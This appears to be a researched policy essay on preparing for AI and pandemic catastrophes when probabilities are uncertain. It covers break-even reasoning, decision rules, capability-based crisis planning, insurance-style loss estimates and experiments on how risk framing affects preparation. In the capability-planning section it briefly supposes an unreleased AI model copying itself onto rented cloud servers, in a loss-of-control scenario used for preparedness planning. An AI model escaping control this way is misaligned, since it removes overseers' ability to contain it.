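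Tetlock and his co-authors had already given a more favourable example. They asked what a prudent US president would have done differently in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

### When a better estimate changes the decision

Whether either change matters depends on what the available measures cost and how much harm they would prevent. Suppose a measure costs $2 billion and would avert a loss of $100 billion if a disaster happened. On average, it pays for itself if the probability of the disaster is above a break-even point:

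break-even probability = cost ÷ loss averted = 2 ÷ 100 = 2%

A planner needs to know only whether the risk is above or below 2%. If advisers' estimates range from 5% to 40%, they disagree by a factor of eight, but the measure is worth buying on any of their estimates. If the estimates range from 0.5% to 10%, the disagreement matters, and it may be worth paying for more research. The president's estimate in Tetlock's example crosses 2%. The change from 15% to 17% doesn't, although it would matter for a measure that cost $16 billion and averted the same loss. So Taleb's challenge does have an answer, but small differences in probability will only occasionally change a decision.

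However, errors in probability estimates can lead to the wrong decision when the estimates are near the break-even point. Before AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance of doing so by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. A university considering a precaution with a break-even point of 5% would have rejected it based on the superforecasters' estimate but bought it based on the experts'.

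*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) warns that people who receive a low-probability forecast may act as though there is no risk. It also says that forecasters have proved useful mainly for events with probabilities between about 5% and 95%. A break-even calculation helps with the first problem by showing that a 3% risk can be high enough to act on, but it doesn't make the 3% estimate more reliable.

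The example assumes that the measure will certainly work. If it worked only half the time, the break-even probability would double to 4%. The example also assumes that planners know the size of the loss, and Taleb's objection is strongest against this assumption. If the loss averted were $1 trillion instead, the break-even probability would fall to 0.2%. If the loss had no finite average, almost any precaution would seem worth buying. Planners therefore have to assume some limit on the loss, and their decision may depend on the limit they choose.

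Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, recommends that US agencies start from estimated costs and benefits, and that they also be required to make a plausible case in words when the result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

Phillips-Robins argues that policymakers can't escape probabilities, because every choice implies one. New Yorkers who take the subway to work must think the chance of a terrorist attack on the trains that day is negligible, even if they say nobody can put a number on it. Likewise, a government that turns down the $2 billion measure is acting as if the risk were below 2%.

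This fairly describes what the decision amounts to, but it is less helpful to someone who still has to decide, because a probability inferred from a choice can't have guided that choice. The choice may also have had other causes, such as a shortage of money or a failure to consider the risk. Phillips-Robins quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who thought that a political scientist could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubted that anyone would act on it. Phillips-Robins replies that the remedy for bad estimates is better ones, which is good advice when better estimates are available.

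### Planning across many futures

Deep uncertainty means that people don't know or can't agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would supply them. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Farber (2022) thinks it is reasonable to treat this differently from ordinary risk. If two models of the same situation give completely different answers, people probably don't understand the situation, and the truth may be unlike either model. Averaging the answers would hide both problems.

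Planners can use several rules to choose without probabilities. Farber calls maximin, the rule that Kolt considered for AI, a blunt tool. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a paper on climate economics, says that maximin's results are often too conservative. Planners can instead minimise regret by working out how far each option would fall short of the best choice in each possible future, then picking the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Researchers have used this rule to plan investment in agricultural research.

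In the earlier example of light and strict regulation of AI, strict regulation falls 40 short of light regulation if AI is safe (60 against 100), but light regulation falls 800 short of strict regulation if it isn't (−1,000 against −200). Someone who wanted to minimise their largest possible regret would therefore choose strict regulation.

Farber sees more promise in a rule that takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes. The weight on the worst outcome, w, reflects how pessimistic the decision-maker wants to be. With the same numbers, light regulation scores 100 − 1,100w and strict regulation scores 60 − 260w. Strict regulation scores higher if w is above about 5%, which matches the probability threshold in the expected-value calculation.

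When there are only two outcomes, the pessimism weight in Farber's rule is arithmetically the same as a probability. A minister who can't defend a 5% probability may therefore find a 5% level of pessimism just as hard to defend. Farber supports the rule partly on political grounds, arguing that elected officials and the public can understand the questions it raises, so officials can make the value judgement openly instead of leaving it inside an expert's calculation.

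A broader approach, called decision making under deep uncertainty, looks for options that work acceptably in many futures instead of the best option for one. In a version developed at RAND, a US research organisation, analysts follow these steps:

1. They describe hundreds or thousands of futures, each based on different assumptions.
2. They use computer models to work out how each candidate plan would perform in each future.
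3. They identify the conditions in which a plan fails.
4. They redesign the plan to deal with those conditions and run the process again.

Planners also choose signposts, which are observable developments that will prompt them to revise the plan. For example, a coastal town might build a sea wall for a half-metre rise in sea level and buy enough land to make the wall higher later. Its signpost could be a rise of 30 centimetres, if that would leave enough time for the work. The town wouldn't need to know the probability of a one-metre rise by 2080.

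The town would still have to decide which futures to consider. If it ignored a ten-metre rise, that would presumably be because such a rise seemed too unlikely. Phillips-Robins makes a similar point about rules that apply precaution only to "plausible" catastrophes, since the cut-off for plausibility is a probability. But people can often agree that a future deserves consideration even when they can't agree on whether its probability is 3% or 6%. The approach still requires judgements of likelihood, but they can be much rougher.

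### A pilot for AI crises

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, a pilot study that Mengesha, Collins and colleagues published in August 2026, applies these ideas to AI. It criticises "predict-then-act" planning, in which governments rank risks by likelihood and impact and then prepare for the highest ranked. The UK's official assessment, for instance, leaves out some risks that are too far off or seem too unlikely.

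Capability-based planning, an alternative to planning around probabilities, starts from what a government must be able to do across many scenarios. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Without knowing how likely this is, officials can still work out who would detect it, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally order the cloud company to shut the computers down.

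The team assembled 28 scenarios about loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each threat, they chose three either-or features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios that covered the eight possible combinations. They did this to avoid the bias in an earlier US government list, in which 12 of the 15 disaster scenarios involved terrorism.

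They also listed 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off a deployed AI system. For every scenario, raters decide whether it creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score how effective the capability would be and how much harm using it would cause, both on three-point scales. The team had time to rate only 13 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each one.

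A government can apply different decision rules to the ratings. For example, it could favour capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing serious harm, or only those with no substitute. Mengesha and colleagues found that coordination, specifically mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, came first under most of the rules they tried. If a larger study confirmed this, a government could begin preparing before agreeing on how likely the threats were or how much risk to accept. The researchers suggest starting by choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis, which would cost little.

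Counting only capabilities that would alter the course of a crisis changed the ranking. Mobilising institutions met this test in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system met it in 32%, more than any other capability. Coordination ranks highly under the other rules partly because almost every crisis requires some of it. A government that concentrated on the most widely useful capabilities could be well prepared to coordinate a response but unable to shut down a dangerous system. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so lacking even one could cause the whole response to fail.

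Mengesha and his co-authors treat these results as an illustration of the method. They did the rating themselves, and governments have never used some of the capabilities, so those ratings are informed guesses. They also describe what governments would need, but don't check what any of them already has.

A more basic limitation is that giving every scenario equal weight isn't neutral, as the team acknowledges. If a library contained 20 cyberattacks and eight seizures of power, capabilities that help against cyberattacks would tend to rank highest, much as if planners had judged cyberattacks two and a half times as likely. Explicit weights would make this judgement visible but would require the predictions that the method is meant to avoid. The team made similar judgements when it limited the study to four severe threats. A library that included mass unemployment might have produced a different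 ranking.

The method also doesn't tell governments when to invest. If each capability takes five years to build and a government can fund only a few at a time, it still needs some idea of which crises could come first.

### Pricing imaginary disasters

Capability ratings show what might help in a crisis, but not how much to spend on it. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes estimating losses from an AI disaster by copying the US terrorism insurance programme that produced the imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. Every year the Treasury describes an attack in detail and requires all but the smallest insurers in the programme to estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. A model of an attack on nuclear power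 plants estimated total losses of more than $240 billion.

The programme of exercises costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. More than 700 insurers took part in 2017, by one estimate, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. Carpenter and colleagues think even rough estimates for AI would be useful, because writing a detailed scenario encourages people to think of countermeasures.

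The insurers estimate the loss assuming the attack has happened, so they don't have to say how likely it is. A planner can use such an estimate to calculate how likely a disaster must be for preventing it to be worth the cost. If an AI disaster would cost $240 billion and a $2.4 billion measure would prevent it, the planner only has to judge whether the disaster's probability is above 1%. *Dark Speculation*, which Carpenter wrote with different co-authors, proposes that underwriters estimate the probabilities as well.

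The difference matters because Carpenter and his co-authors expect insurers to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters. Loss estimates alone can't do this, because an insurer can carefully calculate the cost of an absurd scenario, and a published figure of $240 billion could make people more frightened of it. Somebody has to estimate a disaster's probability to show that it is implausible.

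CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers lack the data on the frequency and severity of AI losses that they need to set prices, and recommends a federal database of AI incidents. Carpenter and his co-authors answer that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in autumn 2001, and that many AI disasters would cause familiar kinds of damage. Their argument is convincing for a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, since insurers already know a good deal about interrupted services. Their argument is less convincing for a global disaster in which one failure sets off others, a possibility they acknowledge. An estimate for one specific attack would miss much of the extreme harm that concerns Taleb.

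### Which kinds of preparation can do without probabilities

Contingency planning depends least on probabilities. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) considers how to reduce harm, assuming a dangerous capability already exists and has spread. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving away access to its files. The company could make its employees' contact details harder to find, which would help it avoid the attack. It could defend itself by requiring a second person's approval to open sensitive files. It could also limit the damage from a theft by mixing false documents with the real ones. The company could take any of these measures without knowing when such attacks will begin.

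Bernardi and colleagues expect this sort of adaptation to become more important as AI gets cheaper to develop. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Once hundreds of small developers can afford a capability, rules that cover a few large ones do little to restrain it.

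*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares preparing for AGI to military planning. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Some investments, such as government experts who can test AI systems, would be useful whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2050. Other policies make sense only on particular timelines. Imposing strict safety requirements now assumes that AGI may come soon, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs assumes that there will be time to respond.

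Even the first kind of investment uses money that could go elsewhere. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use the possibility of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of spending. A government can begin with cheap measures that help in many crises, such as backup power for hospitals, without estimating how likely each crisis is. But once it has to choose between expensive measures for different crises, it needs at least a rough idea of which crises are more likely.

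Early warning requires more judgement about likelihood. A laboratory can test whether a model helps amateurs make pathogens without estimating how likely that is. But the laboratory has to decide what else to test for and what result should raise an alarm, and a more sensitive test will usually produce more false alarms.

Sarma and his co-authors suggest reassessing plans if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they do more than half of AI research. They don't want these signs to trigger a fixed response, since governments can't foresee the circumstances. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and mastered difficult benchmarks without dramatic changes in policy. That history could also be an argument for if-then commitments, since governments were free to reassess their policies each time and mostly carried on as before.

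Forecasters can help decide which signs to watch. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose groups of short-term questions that are each linked to the same long-term danger but only loosely to one another. If several of the events in a group happen, they provide stronger evidence than one sign counted several times. Based on earlier tournaments, the paper expects the most useful forecasters to be people who update their views promptly rather than people who can see decades ahead. It argues that forecasts would be worth having even if they improved judgement only one to five years ahead. Two years' notice would be enough to set up the one-year shutdown procedure in the earlier example, but not to complete the ten-year research programme.

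Forecasting itself is hard to do without probabilities. A forecaster can give a range of dates instead of a percentage, but the range is of little use unless people know how confident the forecaster is that the event will fall within it.

The other two activities also need some forecasting. Bernardi and his co-authors describe adaptation as a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses and measuring how well they work, and they include forecasting in the first step. One of their examples is the US defence research agency DARPA, which invested in protecting infrastructure from cyberattacks because it expected AI tools that find software flaws to become widely available. DARPA had to judge that such tools were likely enough to justify the expense, but it didn't need to know what year they would arrive.

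## What experiments show about describing a risk as unpredictable

Officials deciding whether to fund a precaution usually rely on someone else's description of the risk. Critics of the black swan label believe that calling a risk "unpredictable" makes officials prepare less for it, and experiments can test this.

Calling a disaster unpredictable may mean that nobody knows when it will happen, how far people can go before they trigger it, or how much harm it will do. Listeners may also conclude that nothing they do will help. The experiments link inaction mainly to not knowing the threshold that triggers the disaster and, less firmly, to believing that nothing will help. Uncertainty about the amount of harm made little difference where researchers tested it, and giving people a date for advanced AI hardly changed which policies they supported.

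### Probabilities in numbers and in words

Intelligence agencies often avoid putting numbers on their judgements. A 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iraq explained that numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". If that worry is right, officials who see a percentage will trust it too much and take more risks.

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested whether people respond differently to a proposal when its probabilities are given as percentages rather than words. The participants were US and foreign military officers and civilian officials, plus a larger online sample. They read fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents, with probabilities given either as words, such as "likely", or as matching percentages, such as 65%. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how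 strongly they supported going ahead and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

Numbers generally made people more cautious than words did. Among 199 officials who read only about the hostage rescue, using numbers instead of words lowered average support for going ahead from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. Both differences are about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. In the online sample of 1,458 people, numbers lowered support for acting by 0.45 points across the three stories.

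In another group of 208 officials, who read all three stories, numbers lowered support for acting by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. So the evidence that numbers make officials warier of risky action comes mostly from one story and one group.

The effect was largest when the odds were middling. Online, stating the odds as numbers reduced support by 0.75 points in those versions, but by only 0.16 in the most favourable ones. Perhaps a reader who favours a rescue can imagine success on reading "likely", but on reading "65%" remembers that it may fail about one time in three.

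The experiment bears on the black swan label only indirectly, because both groups received a probability and neither was told that it was unknowable. Acting was also the risky choice in these stories. With advanced AI, the risky action might be releasing a powerful new model, and numbers might then make officials usefully warier. But if the proposed action were an expensive precaution, the same preference for waiting could delay it.

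Numbers did have a drawback when people had to produce the estimates themselves. In a second experiment, the 208 officials and 1,561 online participants judged how likely various statements about world affairs were to be true, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from seven set phrases, and the effect was largest among the worst estimators. One possible reason is that an analyst who is nearly sure may start from 100% and come down only to 90% or 95%, while the official phrase "very likely" covers probabilities as low as 80%.

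A government that asks its advisers for numbers about AI may therefore get estimates that are clearer but too confident. Friedman and colleagues think training could correct the overconfidence. Analysts who use vague language, however, can reinterpret it after the event to deflect criticism.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Some disasters happen only if people cross a limit that nobody can locate. By one estimate, the carbon dioxide concentration that would endanger the polar ice sheets is between 350 and 550 parts per million. Countries that want to stay below the limit have to agree on how much each will cut emissions without knowing how much is enough.

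In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) studied this problem with games in which players pay to avoid a shared loss. They found that the fear of crossing a known threshold made cooperation almost certain. Cooperation held up when players didn't know how much they would lose, but collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports a later experiment that varied how much players knew about the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would succeed if the uncertainty was below a certain level and fail if it was above. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe the rules. Groups of ten played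 once. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip anyone bought paid €0.05 to each player. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every player lost €15. Players could propose a group target and pledge a contribution beforehand, but neither was binding.

The rules imply where the dividing line should be. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the group is one chip short. Whoever buys that chip pays €1 and saves €15, so it is worth buying. Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and the group's total is somewhere in that range. One more chip lowers the chance of disaster by about 1%, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer gets back €0.20 for a €1 chip. The chip is worth €2 to the group, but each player does better by leaving someone else to buy it.

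In general, if the range of possible thresholds is w chips wide, an extra chip is worth this much to its buyer:

value = €15 ÷ w + €0.05

That is more than the €1 price only if w is below about 16. The results fit the prediction closely:

| Where the threshold could be | Approximate value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
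| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Even below the dividing line, an expensive chip is worth buying only if the other players buy enough to bring the total close to the threshold. If they buy only cheap chips, one player can't make up the difference. This probably explains why some groups failed even when they knew the threshold exactly.

The same arithmetic explains why uncertainty about the amount of harm matters less. If the loss might be €10 or €20 instead of a certain €15, buying the last chip needed to reach a known threshold still saves a player at least €10. Players don't need to know how bad the disaster will be, as long as they know that it will cost them far more than preventing it.

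In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Groups generally did worse when the threshold was uncertain, and worst when they also didn't know the probabilities of the possible thresholds. This last condition resembles deep uncertainty, and the result is the best experimental support for the idea that not knowing the probabilities leads people to do less. Early offers to share the burden fairly helped the groups cope.

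Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether an early warning could rescue cooperation that had started badly. They put 240 people from an Australian university into groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If a group's total contributions didn't reach a threshold, each player lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Two-thirds of the groups that knew only the range received an unexpected update in round six, which narrowed it to either $84–156 or $108–132.

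Only the narrower update increased cooperation and made disaster less likely, though it didn't reliably prevent disaster. An early-warning system that signals only that a danger is "somewhere ahead" might therefore leave rivals behaving much as before.

AI companies are in a similar position to these players if all would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe but each loses business by holding back, particularly as they disagree about which capabilities are dangerous. The games suggest that they could fail to cooperate even if they took the danger seriously. The players weren't fatalistic, and a more encouraging message wouldn't have changed the value of a chip. A narrower range or a penalty for withholding chips could have changed their decisions.

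This makes the label partly irrelevant, since the uncertainty would remain whatever people called it. But the label could still do harm if it persuaded people that the range was wider than it is, or that research couldn't narrow it.

In their review of earlier experiments, Hurlstone and colleagues note that players cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face only gradual damage. Similarly, a company that believes AI becomes dangerous at some unknown level of capability may be more careful than one that expects harm to grow steadily.

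Other experiments suggest ways to help groups reach a target. When groups had to reach an intermediate target halfway through a game, they were modestly more likely to reach the final one. Non-binding pledges helped considerably in another game, where rich players used them to show poorer ones that they would pay more. In both games, the players knew the final threshold. When people don't know the threshold, they tend to pledge less than they propose for the group and then contribute less than they pledged.

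Real negotiations last longer than these hour-long laboratory experiments, and governments can inspect and punish one another. Each row of the table also represents only ten groups, so the difference between 80% and 40% is four groups. The contrast between a known threshold and a very uncertain one is much better supported, since several experiments have found it. That finding applies to precautions that need rivals to cooperate, and not to those like a hospital's backup generator, which benefits the hospital whatever other hospitals do.

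### Earthquakes and the belief that nothing will help

Nobody can predict the day of an earthquake, but engineers know a good deal about which buildings will collapse. People who overlook this difference may decide that preparing is pointless. A 1980s survey in an earthquake-prone area found that people who agreed with fatalistic statements, such as "there is nothing anyone can do about earthquakes", had prepared less. The survey can't show whether the fatalism came before the lack of preparation, since people who haven't prepared may adopt fatalism as an excuse.

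McClure and Velluppillai (2013), in *The effects of news media reports on earthquake attributions and preventability judgments*, ran an experiment on news coverage of the earthquake that struck Christchurch, New Zealand, in February 2011. They gave each participant, a member of the public in Wellington, one of two short articles compiled from real newspaper extracts. The fatalistic article described general devastation and quoted a builder who said that when the ground moves like that, "there's nothing you can do". The informed article explained that most modern buildings had stood up well and that many older ones had collapsed.

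The 75 people in the analysis rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely it was that someone could have prevented the damage. The average was 3.93 after the fatalistic article and 5.07 after the informed one, a large difference. Readers of the informed article also blamed building design more (4.78 against 3.92). Both groups blamed the strength of the earthquake about equally, so the informed readers still saw it as a powerful natural event.

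Because one article claimed outright that nothing could be done, the result partly shows that people absorb what they have just read. Other evidence suggests that facts about the buildings also affect people's judgments in their own right. McClure, Sutton and Wilson (2007) ran three studies with scenarios based on earthquakes in Japan and California. People considered the damage more preventable when the scenario mentioned that the buildings were poorly designed.

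However, reading one article didn't change people's wider outlook. Both groups in the Christchurch study were equally fatalistic about earthquakes in general, and both estimated that about 52% of the city's buildings had been badly damaged. So a single use of "black swan" probably can't make people fatalistic about AI either, although years of such articles might.

The researchers didn't check whether anyone prepared afterwards. Hurnen and McClure (1997) came closer in *The Effect of Increased Earthquake Knowledge on Perceived Preventability of Earthquake Damage*. They asked residents of a Wellington suburb 15 factual questions about reducing earthquake damage, then went through the answers with them using photographs and diagrams. Among the 96 people who finished, the average rating of how preventable damage and deaths were rose from 3.4 to 4.0 on a five-point scale. The study had no comparison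 group, so some of that rise may have been politeness to the researcher who had just marked their answers.

The residents also ticked off the preparations they had already made. Those who had thought from the start that damage was preventable were no better prepared than the rest (the correlations were −0.05 and −0.11, both consistent with zero). Those who knew more facts were slightly better prepared (the correlation was 0.21, so knowledge accounted for about 4% of the variation in preparation).

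In NZSM Online's *Earthquake Perceptions*, McClure argues that people must see damage as controllable before they will choose to prepare, but that this belief alone may not be enough. Hurnen and McClure suggest that some residents regarded preparation as the government's job.

Overconfidence in prediction can also stop people preparing. After an earthquake killed more than 5,000 people in and around Kobe, Japan, in 1995, one writer reported that many residents had known the risks and how to prepare, but hadn't done so because they believed earthquake prediction was advanced enough to give them a warning. Hurnen and McClure cite this report without testing it. If the report is right, telling residents that earthquakes were unpredictable would have given them a reason to prepare, consistent with Taleb's advice not to rely on prediction.

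Two psychological theories help explain why the same message could encourage one person and discourage another. Protection motivation theory, which Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975, holds that people consider how serious a threat is, whether a precaution would work, and whether they are able to take it. Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from 1992, predicts that frightened people will try to reduce the danger if they believe they can protect themselves. If they believe they can't, they will try to reduce the fear instead, for instance by denying the threat or refusing to think about it.

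Interviews with householders are consistent with this. *Salient Beliefs About Earthquake Hazards and Household Preparedness* says the beliefs that influence whether people prepare include confidence in their own ability and the expectation that preparing will work. It notes that earlier research found little or no direct link between preparation and beliefs about the risk itself.

According to these theories, the effect of calling AI a black swan should depend on whether the warning comes with a way to act on it. A minister who hears only that AI may cause a disaster nobody can foresee has no way to cope with the threat, but could act immediately if the warning included a proposal to choose a lead agency for AI emergencies. The theories mostly concern individuals protecting themselves, though, and a minister also has to consider budgets, voters and the risk of looking foolish.

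### Dates and warnings about AI

If people are passive about a risk because they don't know when it will arrive, giving them a definite, near date should make them more likely to act. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 US adults. Three groups each read expert predictions that AI would be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by one of three years: 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group read no timeline.

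UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that predictions with nearer dates didn't increase support for limiting automation, retraining workers or paying everyone a basic income. Taken together, the three groups that read predictions worried slightly more about unemployment than the group that read none, but their views on policy were no different. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), 2060 was the only date that significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more believable than a prediction of imminent upheaval.

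So naming an early date is unlikely to win campaigners much support for their policies. The result is also some evidence against the idea that people do nothing because they lack a date, since giving them one made so little difference. But no participant read that the date was unknowable, and the study was about jobs, not catastrophe. Officials might also react differently, because a date can determine which projects they have time to finish.

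Warnings about catastrophe change opinions, at least briefly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant saw five headlines about existential risk, present harms such as bias, or AI's benefits, except for a control group that saw none. In two of the experiments, the existential risk headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms didn't consistently fall, which suggests that people can worry about a speculative danger without neglecting the harms they already know.

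A live event seems to have had a stronger effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard University estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe if companies developed advanced AI unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% before a talk and discussion to 70% afterwards, and 96% of those who answered afterwards agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates least. People who choose to attend a talk on AI risk aren't typical of the public, and agreeing that something is a priority doesn't commit them to acting on it.

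In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and asked which were most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about existential risk ranked lowest. The researchers, who work for organisations that try to influence AI policy and public opinion, argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers outside their experience.

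Their survey doesn't test those explanations. It also ranks messages only against one another, so the lowest-ranked theme could still make people more willing to act than no message at all, which would be consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's results. None of the six themes was "unpredictable risk", so the survey can't show whether people reacted to the uncertainty or to the subject of extinction.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a packet of articles about catastrophic risk. One passage described AI's advance as "rapid and unpredictable", compared its possible power to that of nuclear weapons and called for immediate action. After reading the packet, participants were less confident that testing could make AI safe. The data were about 37 times more probable if their confidence had changed than if it hadn't.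 They also took a less positive view of AI's effect on society, and the evidence for that change was much stronger.

Lower confidence in testing could discourage early warning, because people have little reason to fund tests they think don't work. It could equally lead people to demand better tests, but Hou and colleagues didn't ask participants about this. The packet contained several pages of alarming material, so the change in confidence can't be attributed to the word "unpredictable". The researchers also asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, without varying their order, so part of the change may come from the questions.

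Their main experiment gives less support to the idea that labels are powerful. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems, and half the versions used human terms, such as how models "think". When Hou and colleagues combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on nearly every measure. Swapping "black swan" for "rare disaster" in an otherwise identical briefing might matter just as little. The label could have more effect if readers take it as information, for example as an expert's judgement that nobody can see the disaster coming.

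### Testing the label itself

None of these experiments changed the words "black swan" while keeping the rest of the message the same. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could recruit members of the public and people who write emergency plans for governments, hospitals and companies. Everyone would read the same short briefing about a possible AI failure that shuts down hospital computer systems, except for the label. A third would read that the failure is a black swan, a third would read that it is a grey rhino, and the rest would see no label. Half the people in each group would also get a list of affordable precautions.

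Participants would then divide a fixed budget among forecasting, contingency planning, early warning and an unrelated project such as road repairs. The researchers should also invite everyone to a free planning exercise a week later and record who attends, because opinions are a poor guide to behaviour.

If the critics are right, people who read "black swan" will give more money to the roads and fewer of them will attend the exercise. If Kolt and McAleese are right about what the label encourages, these readers will shift money from forecasting to other kinds of preparation, and total spending on preparation will stay the same or rise. The efficacy theories predict that any harm from the label will be largest among people who didn't see the list of precautions.

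The researchers should ask participants what they took the label to mean, since experts disagree about it. Other groups could each read a plain sentence instead of the label, such as "nobody knows when this will happen", "nobody knows what level of AI capability would cause this", "nobody knows how much damage this would do" or "there is little anyone can do about this". Comparing their budgets with those of the black swan group would show which sentence affects budgets most like the label does. Asking how much participants trusted the adviser who wrote the briefing would help separate those who accepted the warning and gave up from those who didn't believe it.

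To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two labels, the study would need about 390 people per label, or nearly 1,200 across all the labels. The Christchurch experiment had fewer than 40 people per article and could reliably detect only differences more than three times that size. Testing whether the list of precautions changes the label's effect by 0.2 standard deviations would take about 4,700 people. Recruiting that many is feasible online but not among officials, of whom Friedman and colleagues recruited 407.

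Testing whether the label's use as an excuse after a disaster affects preparation would take a separate experiment. Volunteers could manage an imaginary company and decide how much of their own earnings to spend on safety. After an accident, a panel of other volunteers would set each manager's fine. In half the sessions, managers would know from the start that they could defend themselves by calling the accident a black swan. If those managers spent less on safety than the others, the excuse would have reduced preparation before any accident happened.

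## What pandemic preparedness shows

Commentators called COVID-19 a black swan within weeks, although governments had estimated the chance of a pandemic, written plans for one and rehearsed them. Records of that work show what officials believed before anyone needed an excuse, which is evidence that experiments can't provide.

### Black swan or white swan

*Is coronavirus really a black swan event?*, an article in The Week by James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, cites two early headlines. Politico reported that President Trump faced a "black swan" threat to the economy and his re-election, and the New Yorker reported that the White House was fretting about one. Pethokoukis objected that the metaphor lets governments evade responsibility. He accepted the 2008 financial crisis as a black swan, because most experts had thought such a collapse impossible. But many Americans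 could easily have named several dangerous outbreaks from the two decades before the pandemic, and the 2011 film *Contagion* had depicted a virus with a similar origin.

The New Yorker's *The Pandemic Isn't a Black Swan* reports that Taleb was "irritated" when people called the pandemic a black swan. He considered it a white swan because he and others had predicted it. He complained that governments had refused to spend pennies in January and would now have to spend trillions. Tetlock settled on calling the pandemic "grayish".

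The economist John Kay distinguishes improbable events from unimaginable ones in *Coronavirus* (2020). He observes that when the first convict ships left for Australia, nobody would have offered odds of a thousand to one that all its swans were white, because the question would not have occurred to them. The example is historically inaccurate, because Dutch sailors had brought back black swans decades earlier, but it still illustrates the distinction. Kay counts pandemics and out-of-control AI among the threats that people can at least perceive.

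In The Conversation's *Coronavirus is significant but is it a true black swan event*, McGillivray (2020), who runs a Canadian institute for disaster research, predicted that the black swan label would lead people to treat COVID-19 as "astronomically rare" and fail to prepare for the next pandemic. He also predicted that those responsible for the failures would use its supposed rarity as a "crutch". He pointed out that even a pandemic with a 1% chance of happening each year has almost a 40% chance within 50 years. He made both predictions in May 2020, too early for anyone to check them.

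### The warnings before 2020

In September 2019, three months before the first known cluster of COVID-19 cases in Wuhan, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, convened by the World Bank and the World Health Organization, published its first annual report, *A World at Risk*. The report warned that a fast-moving respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out about 5% of the world economy, and it called on leaders to take seven urgent actions.

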